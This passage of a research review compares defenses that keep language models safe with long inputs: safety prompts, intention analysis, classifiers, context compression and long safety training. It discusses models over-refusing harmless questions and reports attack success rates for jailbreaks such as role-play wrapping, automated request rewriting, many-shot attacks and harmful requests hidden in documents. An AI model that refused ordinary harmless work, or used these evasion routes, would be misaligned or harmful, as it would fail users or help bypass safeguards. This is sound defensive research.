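GPT-4o's score of 95.2% with Goal Prioritization may reflect plain refusals. In a test on 250 safe and 250 unsafe responses, the judge had F1 scores of 0.917 for safe responses and 0.922 for unsafe ones, which implies that it mislabeled about 29 of the safe responses and 11 of the unsafe ones. If it mislabeled safe responses at that rate (12%) in the main test, a model that always responded safely would score only 78% to 88% with a document, depending on how often both errors fell on the same case. GPT-4o's responses must therefore have been easier to label than those in the judge's test,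 as plain refusals would be, because a judge seldom mistakes one for harmful content. Refusing is right for many LongSafety instructions, but some are mild enough for a balanced answer.

Safety prompts can also interfere with harmless work. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found that Self-Reminder lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 61.8% to 27.7%, close to what guessing would give. Its accuracy didn't fall on two easier tests, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions changed by at most about two points. A company that adds a safety prompt should therefore test the prompt on its own model and tasks. For long inputs, the tests should include harmless questions about documents on sensitive subjects.

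### Stating the aim before answering

A model can also write out what the user wants before it answers. In the two-step method from *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, the model first states the essential intention of the input, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then answers under instructions to keep that intention in mind and follow its safety policy. The researchers tested eight models on several kinds of jailbreak, including ones that hide harmful questions in role-play. For the five most vulnerable models, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8%.

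The method may work largely as a safety prompt, rather than because of the stated intention. When the researchers replaced the intentions with a placeholder or random tokens but kept the safety instruction in the second step, attack success on one dataset stayed below 10%, much lower than without the defense. On another dataset, MPT-30B recognized nearly all the harmful aims but still gave harmful responses in 19% of cases.

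The extra step takes time and can make ordinary answers worse. Llama 3 8B took 10.6 seconds per input instead of 7.4, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 78.8% to 69.6%. Other models lost less on that test, and two gained slightly. Combining both steps into one saved time but weakened the defense for ChatGLM-6B, the least capable model tested. On one dataset, attacks against it succeeded 39% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

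Yeo and colleagues tested the same method against more persistent attacks. They also trained models to state the aim of every request before answering, a method they call Intent-FT. The training data for the open models contained 100 disguised harmful requests and about 500 ordinary ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful requests when another model repeatedly rewrote each request to get past the refusal.

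| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 97% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 74% | 60% | 40% |

Intention Analysis barely protected Qwen2.5-7B against this attack. The trained version did much better, although a different automated attack still succeeded against it on 49% of requests. When Yeo and colleagues gave untrained models the aims written by their trained models as extra context, attack success fell substantially for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but less for Qwen. The content of the stated aim therefore seems to matter, at least against stronger attacks.

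Unlike LongSafety's test of safety prompts, this study measured over-refusal, using 250 harmless questions from XSTest. Intention Analysis made the models refuse more of them, while Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer than with no defense. Other defenses led models to refuse a question about how to "smash" an exam, meaning to do well in it, or to infer a plan to cheat. Intent-FT's advantage may come from its ordinary training examples, in which the model states an aim without labeling it safe or harmful.

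Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, trained a small separate model to pick out the words that carry the request. The system copies those words into the system prompt and leaves the user's input unchanged. Across three models and four attacks, average attack success fell from 35% to 1%, compared with 10% for Intention Analysis. The method added only about 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per input. GPT-4 with SecurityLingua refused no questions on four ordinary benchmarks, but these are a weak test of over-refusal because their exam and mathematics questions rarely sound dangerous.

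None of these three studies tested long documents. SecurityLingua's small model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and its training inputs averaged 262 tokens. In the tests, the extracted words made up about 11% of the original prompt. At that rate, a 20,000-token input would produce a 2,200-token extract, in which the request could again be hard to notice.

Stating the aim might still help more with long inputs than with short ones. If a model finds a harmful request thousands of tokens back and restates it clearly just before answering, that would remove the distance that may have weakened refusals in the haystack study. It wouldn't help if the model overlooked the request or stated only the harmless part of the task.

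### Judging the request without the document

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can have a safety classifier check each question before it adds the documents. She et al. measured the benefit by giving five classifiers 6,795 harmful questions, both alone and with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful questions that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

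Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of this average increase. It changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, so its miss rate must have risen by about 19 points (24 × (0.90 − 0.10)). The other four classifiers averaged a rise of about 4 points. Adding one passage changed many verdicts, and adding further passages changed few more.

Telling the classifier to ignore the passages is a poor substitute for removing them. The instruction reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five classifiers, but for four of the five it raised the share of changes that were for the worse. More reasoning helped only a little, with high effort lowering the share of verdicts that GPT-oss-120B changed by about half a percentage point.

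Screening questions without the documents may also cause more false alarms. On 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, adding documents changed about 14% of verdicts, and only a third of those changes made the verdict worse. If these averages are typical, the documents corrected about 9% of the verdicts and spoiled about 5%, so judging such questions alone would produce roughly 5 points more false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that harmless encyclopedia text pushes verdicts toward "safe" whatever the question, which would explain both the missed harm and the reduction in false alarms.

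### When the request alone is misleading

A user might upload a file and ask the model to answer the question on page 12. If the question is how to launder money, a classifier that checks only the user's message won't detect the harmful request. The system can fix this by fetching the page and checking it together with the message, as long as the message clearly identifies the passage.

If the aim is implied by pieces scattered through a document, a defense has no single passage to extract. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, a classifier that read only the neutral question at the end of every input would have to pass every harmful request or block them all. The system has to read the whole document to work out the aim before it can judge the request.

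The opposite mistake is to block a harmless request. Suppose a law student uploads a court ruling on money laundering and asks for a summary of how the defendants hid the money from their bank. Without the ruling, this may look like a request for criminal advice, but the student is asking about facts that a court has published, and a summary would add nothing to them.

One LongSafety case close to this line pairs a study of 76 Dutch court rulings on the cocaine trade with an instruction that asks for ways to take part in that trade. A response could harmlessly report the study's findings, but adding practical advice would make it harmful. Lu and colleagues similarly note that, without context from the document, their judge may wrongly label a response unsafe when it repeats the document's attack methods to explain a defense. Removing the document summary lowered the judge's accuracy from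 92% to 89.6%, or 12 more errors in 500 responses.

A system could run the classifier twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare the verdicts. The table shows possible verdicts in three situations.

| Input | Verdict on request alone | Verdict with document | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that points to a harmful passage | Safe | Unsafe | Block |
| Harmless question about a court ruling | Unsafe | Safe | Answer |
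| Harmful request with harmless filler | Unsafe | Safe, because the classifier misses the harm | Block |

Blocking an input when either verdict is "unsafe" stops both harmful requests but also blocks the law student's. Blocking only when both verdicts are "unsafe" lets all three inputs through. The court ruling and the harmful request with filler produce the same pair of verdicts, so no rule based on the verdicts alone can block one and allow the other.

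The system needs more information, such as whether the answer goes beyond the ruling. It could get this by checking the finished answer against the document. That check can be unreliable too, since She et al. found that adding documents also changed how classifiers labeled answers.

### Shortening the document

Lu and colleagues suggest removing content on harmful topics from long inputs and reducing the rest to its main points. In their length test, the 500 most relevant words caused nearly all of the GPT models' drop in safety. A good summary would keep much of that material, so summarizing might not help those models much, though it might help the Llama 3.1 models more. Removing harmful topics would also remove the material about the crime that someone like the law student needs to read.

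Context compression can also mean replacing text with a short series of vectors, which the answering model reads instead of tokens. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests in this form. They used two kinds of encoder to turn text into vectors. ICAE produces a fixed number of vectors, while ARC-Encoder produces a number that varies with the input. Developers train both to preserve the meaning of the text, without any safety examples.

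The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests before and after compression.

| Model and encoder | AdvBench | HarmBench | The researchers' own requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 99.6% → 91.0% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 97.4% → 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.7% → 20.4% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.8% → 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 93.5% → 70.2% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 96.2% → 36.5% |
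| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 42.9% → 31.5% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 20.5% → 9.0% |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons. Most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the five-point drop for Mistral-7B v0.3 on HarmBench could be. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or near zero.

These figures measure how often the models refused, not how often they complied. Published examples include harmful advice from the compressed versions, but a model could also fail to refuse because it misread the vectors. The study compared answer quality only between compressed versions, so it doesn't show how much ability the models lost through compression.

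The test also differs from ordinary document compression because Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's whole request, while most systems compress a document and leave the question as ordinary text. The results therefore don't show that compressing a document makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful question in plain text. They do suggest a risk when the harmful request is inside the compressed material, as with the question on page 12.

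To find out why refusals fell, Nguyen and Lin measured the models' internal refusal signal. For harmful requests that the models normally refused, the signal was strongly positive when the requests were plain text and negative after ICAE compression. They conclude that compression keeps a request's meaning but loses the features that trigger a refusal. The signal can't be the whole explanation, because it also turned negative in Llama-2-7B, which still refused 77% to 91% of compressed harmful requests. They fitted the signal on uncompressed inputs, so it may be inaccurate for compressed ones.

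They also tested a repair called Memory Steering. They encoded each training request twice, once as written and once with a note that it violates safety guidelines. The average difference between the two sets of vectors gives a direction associated with refusal. During use, the system adds this direction to the compressed input. A small classifier controls how much each vector changes, based on how harmful it seems.

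Steering restored most of the lost refusals. On HarmBench, Mistral-7B v0.2's refusal rate rose from 16.5% to 57.5% at the highest strength, the same as without compression, and Llama-2-7B's rose from 77.0% to 97.5%. On AdvBench, the steered Mistral model refused more often than it had with ordinary text (81.2% against 62.7%).

The models still refused almost no harmless requests when the small classifier was used, but refused many more without it, especially Llama-2-7B. Nearly half of the harmless prompts in the dataset had a harmful counterpart on a similar subject, which makes this a better test than one with only everyday questions. But the classifier was trained on prompts from the same dataset, so it may work less well on others. The repair also requires a fixed number of vectors, so it can't be used directly with ARC-Encoder.

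### Training on long safety examples

Training can teach a model to handle a harmful request together with its surroundings, so the system doesn't have to separate them. Huang and colleagues trained six open models on their collection of 17,000 long safety examples. The safe-response score on LongSafetyBench rose for all six, with gains ranging from 3 points (Llama-3.2-3B) to 15 (Qwen2.5-7B). For the two models they tracked during training, most of the improvement came within about 3,200 examples (400 steps of eight).

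LongSafetyBench contains five kinds of task that also appear in the training data and five that don't. All six models improved more on the unseen tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 points on the unseen tasks and less than one on the seen tasks, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 9 on the unseen tasks and lost 4 on the seen tasks. The models evidently learned something more general than how to do the training tasks. That could be a better understanding of harm in long texts, or just a stronger preference for cautious options.

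Huang and colleagues tested general ability, which mostly held up or improved, but they did not test for over-refusal. Testing with harmless questions about the same kinds of document would help distinguish the two explanations.

The benefits extended to inputs longer than the training limit of 32,000 tokens, though not equally in every model. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.6% to 64.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 49.3% to 50.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, given about 1,000 questions.

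Training on long examples also improved safety on short inputs. On a public test that combines short harmful questions with jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score was 5.9% before training. Training on the examples without their long texts raised it to 13.8%, while training on the full examples raised it to 33.7%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The long texts may have taught the models to find a harmful request among other material, which would help with inputs of any length.

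These results cannot be compared directly with those of the safety prompts because the tests score refusals differently. Goal Prioritization raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 71 points on LongSafety, which counts any refusal as safe. Training on long examples raised the model's score by at most 11 points on LongSafetyBench, where some tasks penalize refusing. To compare the two defenses, researchers would have to run both on the same harmful requests and harmless controls.

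Developers can also combine training with changes to the input. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that fine-tuning and cleaning the input each helped somewhat, and together made the attacks much less effective. The models still performed well in harmless conversations and when learning from harmless examples. A cleaning method aimed at the fake assistant replies in these attacks would leave most of the long inputs in LongSafety or the haystack study unchanged, because ordinary documents contain no such replies.
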